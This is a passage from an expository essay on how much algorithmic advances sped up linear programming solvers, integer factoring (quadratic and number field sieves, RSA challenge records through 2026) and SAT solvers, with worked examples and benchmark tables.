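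That is a huge advance in what mathematicians could prove, but nobody was solving real problems with the ellipsoid method. The bound is also a poor guide to practice. Bixby's slides *Linear Programming* (2022) include the log of an interior-point program that solved a problem with 45,083 variables in 31 steps.

### The dispute over speed

Karmarkar presented the algorithm in April 1984 and claimed it was about 50 times faster than simplex on the largest problems he had tried, according to Schrijver's *The New Linear Programming Method of Karmarkar*. In a newsgroup post, Vitanyi (1985) quoted a more specific claim, that it was more than 50 times faster than IBM's program MPSX/370 on problems with several thousand variables. At a 1985 conference in Boston, Karmarkar spoke of speedups of 50 or 100 times. Many in the audience were sceptical and rather annoyed, as Shanno (2012) recalls in *Who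 Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, and AT&T kept claiming strong results without publishing them.

Karmarkar's choice of simplex program for comparison mattered a great deal. Bixby describes a 1986 comparison in which LINDO, a simplex program for personal computers, was 166 times slower than MPSX/370 on a mainframe. The mainframe was only about 15 times as fast as the personal computer, so the programs themselves differed in speed by a factor of about 11, even though both used the simplex method.

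The algorithm also needed a lot of work before it was usable. Each step requires solving a large system of equations. Bell Labs' own *Use of the Cholesky Factorization in the Karmarkar Algorithm* reports that a general program for the original method took prohibitively long on very large problems until its developers found better ways to factorise the equations. Adler, Karmarkar and colleagues (1989), in *An Implementation of Karmarkar's Algorithm for Linear Programming*, reported that a variant compared favourably with MINOS 4.0, a simplex program. But MINOS was mainly for nonlinear problems, so this was a much weaker claim than a fiftyfold lead over IBM.

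AT&T's commercial product, KORBX, combined an interior-point program with an eight-processor supercomputer and cost millions of dollars. A member of the KORBX team told Shanno that KORBX used the simple rescaling from the workshop example, not Karmarkar's projective one. AT&T nevertheless patented the projective algorithm in 1988, and as far as Shanno knows, nobody has implemented it successfully.

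In autumn 1989 Shanno, Irvin Lustig and Roy Marsten compared the results of their own interior-point program, OB1, with the KORBX results that AT&T had finally published. OB1 performed better. AT&T then wrote to tell them that they could not sell OB1 because AT&T owned the patent on all such methods.

### An older method with the same mathematics

At the same Boston conference, Margaret Wright presented a proof by Philip Gill, herself and three colleagues, published in 1986, that Karmarkar's algorithm was a special case of the logarithmic barrier method. This older method adds a penalty for coming close to a limit. For the workshop, it maximises

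30x + 40y + μ[ln x + ln y + ln(7 − x − y) + ln(12 − x − 2y)]

The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so the best point always stays inside the region. When μ is 10, the best point is about 2.4 chairs and 4.2 tables, worth $240. When μ is 1, it is about 2.0 chairs and 4.9 tables, worth $258. As μ shrinks towards zero, the point approaches the true optimum.

In his paper, Karmarkar criticised penalty methods because they gave no clear rule for how much weight to give the penalty. Gill and colleagues showed that his own algorithm amounted to a penalty method with one particular choice of weight.

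The economist Ragnar Frisch had suggested the logarithmic penalty in an unpublished manuscript in 1955. In the Soviet Union, I. I. Dikin published the simple rescaling method in 1967, and American researchers reinvented it in the 1980s without knowing of his work. Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick developed a full theory of barrier methods in a prize-winning 1968 book that included a chapter on interior-point algorithms. They pointed out that the theory covered linear programs but did not pursue this, because they thought the simplex method would be faster.

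They were probably right at the time. Computers had little memory, and nobody had yet developed efficient factorisation for very large systems in which most entries are zero. There was also no good rule for reducing μ, and finding a starting point inside the region could be as hard as solving the problem. Shanno gives Fiacco and McCormick full credit for inventing interior-point methods. He is not neutral, because he fought AT&T over the patent, but the dates support him. Karmarkar contributed a far better guarantee and, just as important, a claim bold enough to make people write the programs.

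### What the competition did for simplex

By the mid-1980s many specialists thought that simplex programs had improved about as far as they could. Bixby, who in 1988 founded the company behind the solver CPLEX, says that a fleet-planning problem from United Airlines, with 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables, changed that view. CPLEX ran for seven hours on a Cray supercomputer without finding a plan that met all the constraints. John Gregory of Cray then solved the problem with OB1 in 20 minutes and advised Bixby to give up on simplex.

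Bixby tried the dual problem instead. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. For the workshop, the dual looks for the lowest total value of the hours and planks at which the inputs to a chair are worth at least $30 and those to a table at least $40. The answer is $20 an hour and $10 a plank, which comes to $260 for 7 hours and 12 planks. A simplex method that works through the dual had existed since 1954, but programs used it mainly for one auxiliary task. Bixby's team turned it into a general solver and added a "steepest-edge" rule, which compares edges by their improvement per unit of distance. With a later version of CPLEX, all on one computer, the airline problem took:

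| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Original (primal) simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, standard rule | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge rule | 273 |

The barrier method was about 20 times as fast as primal simplex, so on suitable problems Karmarkar's claims were at least in the right range. But the improved dual method was five times as fast as the barrier method.

Barrier programs improved in the same years, mostly through engineering. In the early to mid-1990s, CPLEX and the computer maker SGI built a barrier program about 40 times as fast as IBM's. New hardware contributed a factor of 3 to 4, running on eight processors in parallel contributed a factor of 4 to 5, and a better order for eliminating variables contributed another factor of 3 to 4.

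### How much came from new methods?

Bixby later ran old and new versions of CPLEX on the same machines. His largest test used 680 real linear programs and allowed up to four days for each. From 1988 to 2004, better algorithms made CPLEX about 3,300 times faster on average, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. On a log scale, algorithms therefore contributed 52 per cent of the combined speedup, making CPLEX an average of 1.66 times faster each year.

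The 3,300x speedup compares primal simplex in 1988 with the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier for each problem in 2004. Bixby's *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* also compares the modern methods with one another on problems with at least 50,000 constraints, where dual simplex was 2.7 times as fast as primal simplex but only 1.06 times as fast as barrier.

These figures allow a rough split of the log gain between new methods and improvements to the primal simplex method. Going from modern primal simplex to modern dual simplex accounts for 12 per cent. Choosing between dual and barrier for each problem adds to this, because two methods that tie on average can differ widely on individual problems. If each were five times as fast as the other on half of the problems, choosing the faster one would give another 2.2x, and the new methods would account for about 22 per cent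 of the log gain in total. The other 78 per cent, a factor of about 550, would have come from better linear algebra, better rules for choosing edges and other refinements to the primal simplex method.

This split understates Karmarkar's influence because timing tests can't measure indirect contributions. Bixby credits Karmarkar's work with reviving interest in simplex and partly with the early development of CPLEX. In the tests, the direct gain from interior-point methods was modest on average, though large for some problems. On one problem with 837 constraints and 1.3 million variables, barrier took 26 seconds and dual simplex took 416 seconds.

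Solution times for one production-planning problem with 401,640 constraints give some idea of when the gains came. On a single 2.0 GHz computer, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds. Its speed on this problem grew by a factor of about 2.0 a year in the first period and 2.1 in the second. These times show no sign of one great leap followed by minor polishing, though three measurements could easily miss jumps in between. Bixby reports no significant improvement in algorithms for linear programs from 2004 to about 2015, and roughly a threefold gain for simplex on large problems over the next seven years.

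### The 1998 mixed-integer release

The clearest jump in Bixby's tests was the tenfold speedup from the mixed-integer release mentioned earlier, which owed little to new ideas. Mixed-integer solvers first ignore the whole-number requirement and solve an ordinary linear program. If the answer is 2.4 tables, they split the problem into one case with at most 2 tables and another with at least 3, then repeat the process on each.

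Theorists had spent some thirty years finding ways to shorten this search. In 1983 Harlan Crowder, Ellis Johnson and Manfred Padberg modified a commercial program and showed that cutting planes made it possible to solve real problems that had seemed intractable. Tony Van Roy and Laurence Wolsey did much the same with another program in 1987. But the companies that sold solvers barely changed their basic methods from those of the 1970s. For CPLEX 6.5, the 1998 release that brought the tenfold speedup, the developers set out to include as many of the published ideas as they could.

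Bixby measured this in 2007 by running twelve versions of CPLEX on 1,892 problems, all on identical computers. The total gain since 1991 was about 29,000x:

| Step | Speedup | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 6.5, the 1998 release | about 10x | 22% |
| CPLEX 3.0, with a mature dual simplex | about 5.5x | 17% |
| CPLEX 2.1 | about 3.1x | 11% |
| The other eight releases together | about 170x | 50% |

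The other eight releases averaged 1.9x each. Without the 1998 release, the speedup over 16 years is 2,900x. At that pace a tenfold gain takes 4.6 years, longer than the 3.6 estimated earlier but still well under ten. Users had more reason to be impressed than this figure suggests, because arguably for the first time they could solve a good share of real problems with a standard program on its default settings. Bixby thinks the leading researchers would have called this impossible beforehand, although they had published most of the ingredients themselves.

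### Solvers since 2001

Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared solvers from the two ends of that period. Algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs, while hardware had become about 20 times faster. On a log scale, algorithms accounted for 42 per cent of the total speedup for linear programs and 57 per cent for mixed-integer programs. By these averages, linear programming algorithms became about 1.12 times faster each year, a much slower rate than in Bixby's earlier period. But the averages considerably underestimate algorithmic progress because they leave out the many problems that the old solvers could not solve in a reasonable time.

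The most recent change of method uses graphics processors, or GPUs, chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Simplex and barrier methods have to factorise large systems of equations, which is hard to divide among so many small units. First-order methods avoid factorisation. They repeatedly adjust the plan and the prices of the dual problem, using little more than multiplications of the constraint table by a list of numbers, which suits a GPU. But they need many more steps and are slow to reach high accuracy.

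In 2023 Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang reported that their GPU program, cuPDLP.jl, performed about as well as the commercial solver Gurobi on standard test problems. Its basic ideas are much older, but they became competitive only with suitable refinements and chips, so crediting the gain to software or hardware alone makes little sense. A recent survey, *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, lists GPU acceleration among the main advances but still names simplex and interior-point methods as the two most commonly used.

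Independent comparisons have also become harder to find. Hans Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, long the main public test of solvers, dropped CPLEX and its rival XPRESS after their owners demanded the removal of their results in a 2018 dispute. Gurobi withdrew from the benchmarks in August 2024.

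## Did the number field sieve cause a jump in factoring?

Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, whereas companies can have their solvers removed from a benchmark. Factoring also has fixed targets. The encryption scheme RSA relies on numbers n that are products of two large secret primes, and whoever finds the primes can read the messages. In 1991 the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of such products and offered prizes for factoring them.

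The number field sieve is the fastest known method for factoring large numbers of this kind, and in theory it was a huge advance over its predecessor, the quadratic sieve. It first set a record on the list in 1996, for factoring a number that was one digit longer than the previous record.

### Factoring with two squares

Suppose u² and v² leave the same remainder when divided by n. Then n divides u² − v², which equals (u − v)(u + v). If n divides neither u − v nor u + v, its prime factors must be split between them, so u − v and n share a factor. Euclid's algorithm finds that factor about as quickly as a computer can multiply the two numbers.

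The hard part is finding u and v. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, uses n = 2041 to show how Maurice Kraitchik did it in the 1920s. Kraitchik took the numbers just above the square root of n, squared them and subtracted n:

| x | x² − 2041 | Prime factors | Primes with an odd exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 75 | 3 × 5² | 3 |
| 47 | 168 | 2³ × 3 × 7 | 2, 3, 7 |
| 48 | 263 | 263 | 263 |
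| 49 | 360 | 2³ × 3² × 5 | 2, 5 |
| 50 | 459 | 3³ × 17 | 3, 17 |
| 51 | 560 | 2⁴ × 5 × 7 | 5, 7 |

None of these results is a square, but the product of the four in the rows for 46, 47, 49 and 51 is, because the last column of those rows contains each of 2, 3, 5 and 7 exactly twice. That product is 50,400², so 46 × 47 × 49 × 51 and 50,400 have the same square modulo 2041. The two numbers leave remainders of 311 and 1,416 when divided by 2041. The difference between these remainders, 1,105, shares the factor 13 with 2041, which is 13 × 157.

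John Brillhart and Michael Morrison turned this into a routine for computers. Their program fixes a list of small primes and keeps only smooth numbers, those that factor completely into primes on the list. Each smooth number becomes a row of zeros and ones that marks which primes have odd exponents. Once there are more rows than primes, linear algebra always finds a set of rows that adds up to an even number in every column, which means the product of their smooth numbers is a square. The resulting pair of squares may not give a factor, but at least half of the possible pairs do, so the program can try another set. The length of the list is a compromise, because a longer list makes smooth numbers more common but also means the program needs more of them.

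### What the quadratic sieve does

Brillhart and Morrison's program got its candidates from continued fractions and tested them one at a time, and almost every test failed. In 1981 Pomerance saw a way to test a whole range of candidates together. In the example, 5 divides x² − 2041 when x is 46, 51, 56 and so on, and when x is 49, 54, 59 and so on. A program can therefore step through the list five places at a time and divide only the multiples of 5. It does the same for the other primes and their powers, and any value reduced to 1 by the end is smooth. With primes up to ten million, trial division could need 664,579 divisions per candidate, while sieving takes about three steps.

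Pomerance designed the method from estimates of its running time, without any experiments, and had trouble persuading people to try it. The first serious test factored a 47-digit number, when the continued fraction method could already factor 50-digit numbers. Then a team at Sandia National Laboratories programmed it on a Cray supercomputer and began setting records.

### What the number field sieve changes

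The quadratic sieve needs smooth values of x² − n, which are somewhat larger than the square root of n. For a 130-digit n, with x up to a million above the root, these values have about 71 digits. Smooth numbers of that length are extremely rare.

The number field sieve looks for smoothness in smaller numbers. It starts with a polynomial f and a whole number m such that n divides f(m). Let α be a root of f, so that f(α) = 0. For each pair of whole numbers a and b, the method considers a − bm, which is a whole number, and a − bα, which belongs to a larger number system built from α. Each a − bα has an associated whole number, called its norm, which equals b^d·f(a/b), where d is the degree of f. The prime factors of the norm show how a − bα factors.

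The program sieves for pairs (a, b) that make both a − bm and the norm of a − bα smooth. It then picks a set of pairs for which the product of the a − bm values and the product of the a − bα values are both squares. Replacing α with m in the square root of the second product gives two ordinary squares that are equal modulo n, and the rest works as before.

The gain is easiest to see for numbers close to a power. The ninth Fermat number is 2⁵¹² + 1, and eight times that is 2⁵¹⁵ + 8, so f(x) = x⁵ + 8 works with m = 2¹⁰³. If a and b are around a million, a − bm has about 38 digits and the norm, a⁵ + 8b⁵, has about 31. The quadratic sieve would have needed smooth numbers of about 80 digits, even after dividing out a small factor that was already known. The new method needs two numbers to be smooth at once, but shorter numbers are so much more likely to be smooth that it is still faster.

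Most numbers have no such convenient polynomial. The simplest substitute is to write n in base m and use its digits as coefficients. In base 12, 2041 is 1221, so f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 2x + 1 and f(12) = 2041. In this unusually lucky case, the polynomial factors into (x + 1)(x² + x + 1), which immediately gives 2041 = 13 × 157. For a 130-digit n and a polynomial of degree 5, both m and the coefficients can have 26 digits. With a and b around a million again, the two numbers have about 32 and 56 digits, compared with one 71-digit number for the quadratic sieve. That is a much smaller advantage than for the Fermat number.

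The number field sieve's advantage over the quadratic sieve grows as n gets longer. When the length of n doubles, the quadratic sieve's candidates also double in length. The combined length of each pair of candidates in the number field sieve grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the length of n, so it increases by a factor of only about 1.6.

### Comparing the running times

Number theorists express these running times in L-notation:

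L_n[a, c] = exp( (c + o(1)) · (ln n)^a · (ln ln n)^(1−a) )

Here o(1) stands for terms that approach zero as n grows. If a is 0, the running time is polynomial in the number of digits, which would make factoring easy. If a is 1, the running time is a power of n, which is impractical for large n. The continued fraction method has a = 1/2 and c = √2. The quadratic sieve keeps a = 1/2 and lowers c to 1. The number field sieve lowers a to 1/3, with c = (64/9)^(1/3), about 1.923, the figure Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) give in *Quantum Woof*.

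For decades these running times were conjectures, because deriving them required assuming that the candidates are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size. In November 2026 Google published AI-generated papers that proved the number field sieve's running time without such assumptions. The papers contain no faster algorithm, as the security executive Charles Guillemet pointed out in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026).

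Dropping the o(1) terms gives these step counts:

| Digits in n | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Number field sieve is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 3 times slower |
| 155 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 4 times faster |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ | 270 times faster |

The formulas are only a rough guide, because the dropped terms matter at sizes people can factor. They cross at about 124 digits, but Microsoft's *Factoring large numbers with quadratic sieve* puts the practical changeover at around 110. By the formulas, the number field sieve should be 1.3 times faster at 130 digits, but Pomerance reports that it took about 15 per cent of the quadratic sieve's time, making it about 6.7 times faster.

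The formulas are better at predicting how a single method scales. Heinrichs and Januszewski (2026), in *cuda-mpqs*, describe a quadratic sieve that runs entirely on graphics processors. It factored a 100-digit challenge number in 51 seconds on one Nvidia H100. In July 2026 it factored a 155-digit challenge number in 701 H100-hours, apparently the largest number factored with a quadratic sieve. The larger number took about 49,000 times as much GPU time as the smaller one, compared with a predicted 33,000 times.

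### From a letter to a general method

The number field sieve grew out of work on another problem, the discrete logarithm, which is to find the exponent x given g and the remainder of g^x modulo a prime. Don Coppersmith, Andrew Odlyzko and Richard Schroeppel had an algorithm for it that used number systems built from square roots. This inspired John Pollard, who in 1988 sent several people a letter about factoring numbers close to powers. His example was the seventh Fermat number, which the continued fraction method had factored almost twenty years earlier. Pomerance admits that he was not keen at first, because the idea seemed to apply to so few numbers.

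Hendrik Lenstra took it more seriously. With his brother Arjen and Mark Manasse, he factored a 138-digit number and then, in spring 1990, the ninth Fermat number, whose unfactored part had 148 digits. The quadratic sieve's record at the time was 116 digits, and by its running-time formula, the Fermat number would have taken about 380 times as much work. The new method therefore brought a large and sudden gain for numbers of this special form.

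In summer 1989, on a flight to a conference, Pomerance estimated how the method would perform on general numbers if someone could get it to work for them. He was astonished to find that *a* dropped from 1/2 to 1/3. Lenstra had reached the same expression for special numbers some months earlier.

One of several remaining obstacles was that, in the number system of a general polynomial, a product can have only even exponents and still not be a square. Among ordinary whole numbers, −9 is an example, because the prime 3 appears twice but no whole number squares to −9. Leonard Adleman suggested extra tests to catch such products. Modulo 7, −9 leaves a remainder of 5, whereas squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4, so −9 fails. It would pass the same test modulo 5, so the program uses many of them. It adds their results to the rows of zeros and ones, and the linear algebra then produces products that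 are very likely to be squares.

By 1990 Joe Buhler, Lenstra and Pomerance had worked out a complete general method. Most people, including Adleman, still considered it purely speculative. It did not take the record for general numbers for another six years.

### The records and what they cost

These are the main records on the challenge list for which comparable details of the computing exist:

| Number | Digits | Date | Method | Computing |
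|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | 129 | 1994 | Quadratic sieve | More than 10¹⁷ steps over eight months |
| RSA-130 | 130 | 1996 | Number field sieve | 15% of the quadratic sieve's time |
| RSA-240 | 240 | 2019 | Number field sieve | 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 250 | 2020 | Number field sieve | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 260 | September 2026 | Number field sieve on GPUs | 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 270 | September 2026 | Number field sieve on GPUs | About 30 GPU-years |

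Some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits. Schneier on Security's *RSA-240 Factored* (2019) gives the previous record as RSA-768, which has 232 digits and was factored in December 2009. A core-year is a year's work by one core of an ordinary processor, here a 2.1 GHz Intel Xeon.

These records relied on many improvements to each stage of the method. Teams started with the base-m polynomial, but they now search through enormous numbers of polynomials before sieving, because smaller values of f are more likely to be smooth. For RSA-260, the search took 643 of about 4,900 GPU-days.

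Sieving is the largest job and took 2,450 of the 2,700 core-years for RSA-250, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). It is easy to divide because each computer can search its own range. Arjen Lenstra and Manasse had already divided the sieving for the quadratic sieve among volunteers recruited over the Internet. The linear algebra is harder to divide. The matrix for RSA-260 had 656 million rows with about 150 non-zero entries each, and ordinary elimination would soon fill in the zeros. Sparse methods avoid this by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by blocks of vectors, and one of them, block Wiedemann, can run on several separate clusters.

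The idea of moving the work to GPUs was also years old. *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* had shown how to run one part of the search for smooth numbers on a graphics card. For RSA-260, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition moved all the heavy stages to GPUs, with AI coding agents helping to write and tune the programs. The mathematics was the same, but kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that sieving became about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice. Emmanuel Thomé, who worked on RSA-250, told Hall (2026), in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computing as RSA-250. That would be 8,100 core-years, so each of Lu's GPUs did the work of about 600 cores. It is unclear how much of that came from the chips and how much from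 the programming.

Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 with the AI model Claude sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) reports that the run took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs. Lu factored RSA-270 in November, but it is one bit shorter, so RSA-896 still held the record at the start of December.

### Why the records kept growing steadily

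Making factoring several times faster only slightly increases the length of the largest number that can be factored. At around 130 digits, ten extra digits made the quadratic sieve take about 6.5 times as long. The 6.7-fold speedup from the number field sieve in 1996 therefore allowed numbers about ten digits longer to be factored in the same time. According to Grace, records have grown by roughly 5.5 digits a year, so ten digits is about two years of progress.

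The timing of the switch also kept the gain small. People trying to set a record change methods once the new one is faster for their next number, and at that point the two are still almost equally fast. The advantage then grows with the length of the number. According to the formulas, the work needed to factor a 250-digit number with the number field sieve would factor a number of about 211 digits with the quadratic sieve. That difference of 39 digits equals seven years of progress, and it built up over 24 years. Even if the number field sieve is five times as fast as its formula predicts at every size, as it was at 130 digits, the difference is only about 50 digits, or nine years.

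Factoring records show a modest acceleration. They rose from 50 digits in 1980 to 130 in 1996, or 5 digits a year, and then to 232 with RSA-768 by the end of 2009, or about 7.5 a year. The quadratic sieve could have factored a number of about 200 digits with the computing used for RSA-768, which would have kept growth at roughly 5 digits a year. The close match with the earlier rate is partly luck, because budgets and hardware were changing too. Grace found that the processor time used for the records had grown about ten-thousandfold since 1990.

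The number field sieve looks like an obvious jump when measured by the time needed to factor one 250-digit number. Its 270-fold speedup equals 21 years of progress at 1.3x a year. But nobody in 1996 could have factored a number that large with either method, so the speedup was not yet useful at that size.

The quadratic sieve had followed a similar course. Lowering c from √2 to 1 roughly doubled the length of the numbers that people could factor, but the doubling took most of the 1980s, partly because people were reluctant to try the method. Some of the progress also came from later refinements, such as switching to a new polynomial when the values of the first grew too large.

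The most abrupt change in recent decades came from engineering. Between 2009 and 2020 the record rose by 1.8 digits a year, perhaps because the prizes had ended in 2007 and few teams were trying. The 20 digits gained in September 2026 equal about 11 years of progress at that pace. But almost seven years had passed since RSA-250, so under AI Impacts' rule the advance counts for less than five years.

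AI systems have since contributed new attacks as well as faster code. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers, as Kovacs reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026). The 2,048-bit keys in common use are still far too hard to factor. By the number field sieve's formula, factoring one would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896.

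A polynomial-time method would be a larger advance than the number field sieve. Rumours that an AI company had found one spread in November 2026, partly through the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He later wrote that the result he had specific information about posed no imminent danger to any encryption in use, according to America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), and no laboratory had published a new factoring algorithm by the end of that month.

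## How much of the gain in satisfiability solvers came from clause learning?

Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A logical formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false, so trying them all to find one that makes the formula true is impractical beyond a few dozen variables. Yet *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers* (Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva, 2011) reports that solvers can generally handle practical formulas with several million variables. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and find bugs in software.

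The usual explanation for the gain is clause learning, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah brought to SAT in 1996 with a solver called GRASP. The evidence for its importance is mixed. When researchers switched off clause learning in a good solver from 2010, the number of formulas it solved fell by almost half. But on a large modern test, GRASP solves fewer formulas than a 1992 solver without clause learning.

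### Guessing and backtracking

A solver reads the formula as a list of clauses. Each clause lists some literals (a literal is a variable or its negation), and at least one of them must be true. A dinner with five possible guests gives a small example:

| Clause | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1. not Ann, or not Cal, or Dee | If Ann and Cal both come, so does Dee |
| 2. not Cal, or Eve | If Cal comes, so does Eve |
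| 3. not Dee, or not Eve | Dee and Eve cannot both come |
| 4. Cal, or Dee | Cal or Dee comes, or both |
| 5. Cal, or Eve | Cal or Eve comes, or both |
| 6. Ann, or Ben | Ann or Ben comes, or both |

The standard method until the 1990s was DPLL, which Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, George Logemann and Donald Loveland developed in the early 1960s. It guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and guesses again. When a clause becomes false, DPLL returns to the latest guess that still has an untried alternative.

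Suppose DPLL guesses that Ann comes, then Ben, then Cal. Clause 1 now requires Dee and clause 2 requires Eve, which breaks clause 3. DPLL takes back its last guess and leaves Cal out. Clauses 4 and 5 then require Dee and Eve, and clause 3 fails again. Both choices for Cal have failed, so DPLL goes back to Ben and leaves him out. Ben played no part in either conflict, so the same two conflicts happen again. DPLL drops Ann only after these four conflicts, and then finds the answer, which is Ben, Cal and Eve.

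Each irrelevant guest doubles the number of conflicts. If DPLL made guesses about 20 such guests between Ann and Cal, it would run into more than two million conflicts.

### What clause learning adds

A clause-learning solver that makes the same three guesses reaches the same first conflict, but then traces it to its causes. Eve had to come because of Cal, and Dee because of Ann and Cal together. Ann and Cal therefore cannot both come, and the solver records this as clause 7: not Ann, or not Cal. Ben does not appear in this clause, so the solver jumps back to the guess about Ann and cancels the guess about Ben.

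If Ann comes, clause 7 rules out Cal. Clauses 4 and 5 again require Dee and Eve, and clause 3 fails. This time Cal's absence alone causes the conflict, so clause 8 requires Cal to come. The rest follows without guessing. Clause 7 rules out Ann, clause 2 requires Eve, clause 3 rules out Dee and clause 6 requires Ben. The solver needed two conflicts, and it would still need only two with 20 irrelevant guests.

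Clause 7 follows from the first three clauses, so it does not change the set of answers. As Ganesh (2011) explains, a learned clause blocks the failed combination and many others. Clause 7, for example, excludes 8 of the 32 possible guest lists.

The idea was almost twenty years old when GRASP appeared. In 1977 Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman of MIT described a program for analysing electronic circuits, which had to guess the operating state of each transistor. When the guesses led to a contradiction, the program identified the guesses responsible and recorded that combination to avoid trying it again. This is a clear precursor of clause learning, though it worked on circuits rather than on logical formulas in general.

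### From GRASP to Kissat

The solver must detect whenever a clause has only one literal left that could make it true, and thousands of learned clauses make this slower. Earlier solvers kept a counter for each clause and updated it every time one of the clause's variables gained or lost a value. In 2001 a solver called Chaff introduced a faster method, watched literals. It watches just two literals in each clause and does no work on the clause until one of them becomes false. If it watches Cal and Dee in clause 1, it can skip that clause when it guesses a value for Ann, and it has nothing to update when it backtracks.

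Chaff also changed how the solver chooses its next guess. GRASP counted how often each literal appeared in the clauses not yet satisfied, so it had to recount constantly. Chaff gives each literal a score, raises it when the literal appears in a conflict, and lets old scores fade. Choosing the highest score takes little computation and directs the search towards literals from recent conflicts.

MiniSat, a compact solver that also removed redundant literals from learned clauses, followed in 2003. In 2005 the MiniSat team combined it with SatELite, a program that simplifies the formula before the search. In the dinner example, clauses 2 and 5 together mean that Eve comes whether or not Cal does. That excludes Dee, so Cal must come, which excludes Ann, so Ben must come, all without guessing. From 2009, solvers also simplified the formula during the search.

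A solver cannot keep every clause it learns. In 2009 Gilles Audemard and Laurent Simon proposed scoring each learned clause by the number of separate guesses behind its literals and discarding clauses with high scores. Clause 7 scores 2, because its literals depend on the guesses about Ann and Cal. Their solver, Glucose, won the competitions of 2011 and 2012.

To measure what these changes achieved, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2024), in *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving*, repaired the old programs and ran them on identical machines with 5,000 seconds for each formula. Their largest test had 5,355 formulas:

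| Solver | Main novelty | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | DPLL with a better choice of guesses | 831 |
| POSIT (1995) | DPLL | 865 |
| GRASP (1997) | Clause learning | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | Watched literals, scores from conflicts | 1,715 |
| BerkMin (2003) | More weight on recent learned clauses | 2,142 |
| SatELite with MiniSat (2005) | Simplification before the search | 2,598 |
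| MiniSat (2008) | Simplification within the same program | 3,027 |
| Glucose (2011) | Ranking of learned clauses | 3,214 |
| Lingeling (2014) | More simplification during the search | 3,470 |
| MapleSAT (2016) | Alternating settings for solvable and unsolvable formulas | 3,570 |
| Kissat (2020) | Local search to guide the guesses | 3,886 |
| Kissat-MAB (2021) | More stable choice of guesses | 3,953 |

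The table shows no benefit from clause learning before Chaff, though the comparison is a little unfair to GRASP, whose programmers wrote it for much smaller formulas. (Boehm1 originally could not read more than 1,000 variables.) Chaff solved 850 more formulas than POSIT. DPLL solvers had gained only 34 between 1992 and 1995, and at that pace 850 would have taken 75 years, or 69 after subtracting the six years since POSIT, as AI Impacts does. An earlier trend based on two solvers is very weak evidence, and many of the formulas come from competitions held after Chaff, so they probably suit its methods. Even so, only a large correction would bring the figure below ten years.

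The solvers after Chaff solved another 2,238 formulas in twenty years, about 72 per cent of the total increase since 1992. That percentage is a share of formulas solved, not of log gain, which measures speedup. Each additional formula tends to be harder than the last, so the later gains may well be larger than they look.

### Were there more jumps after Chaff?

Both inventors of GRASP have said that SAT solving has had no major performance breakthrough in nearly two decades. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) set out to refute this in *The SAT Museum*. They found that progress was rather slow in most years, with a jump every three to five years. The total improvement since Chaff is very large, but no later step in the table adds more than 456 formulas, about half of what Chaff added.

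It is also hard to say what caused the later jumps. Biere and colleagues link one of them to the arrival of simplification before the search in the mid-2000s. But on 400 formulas from the 2022 competition, BerkMin solved 77, the 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 on its own, and the 2005 combination of SatELite and MiniSat solved 148, so most of the gain came from a better clause-learning program. On the 2004 competition's formulas, SatELite raised MiniSat's total only from 163 to 165.

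The 2023 winner's results show how much a solver's ranking depends on the test set. It solved 285 of that year's 400 formulas, while the 2022 winner solved 232. On the 2022 formulas, the 2023 winner solved 272 and the 2022 winner solved 281. The 2023 winner used a 2012 technique that shortens formulas by introducing new variables, with a better rule for breaking ties. Competitors may submit their own formulas, and several teams had apparently submitted ones that this kind of technique makes easier to solve.

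Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they build solvers and run the competition, so they have an interest in showing progress. Developers also tune new solvers on formulas from earlier competitions. However, new solvers did better on every test set the group tried, including formulas that appeared only after the developers had finished their solvers.

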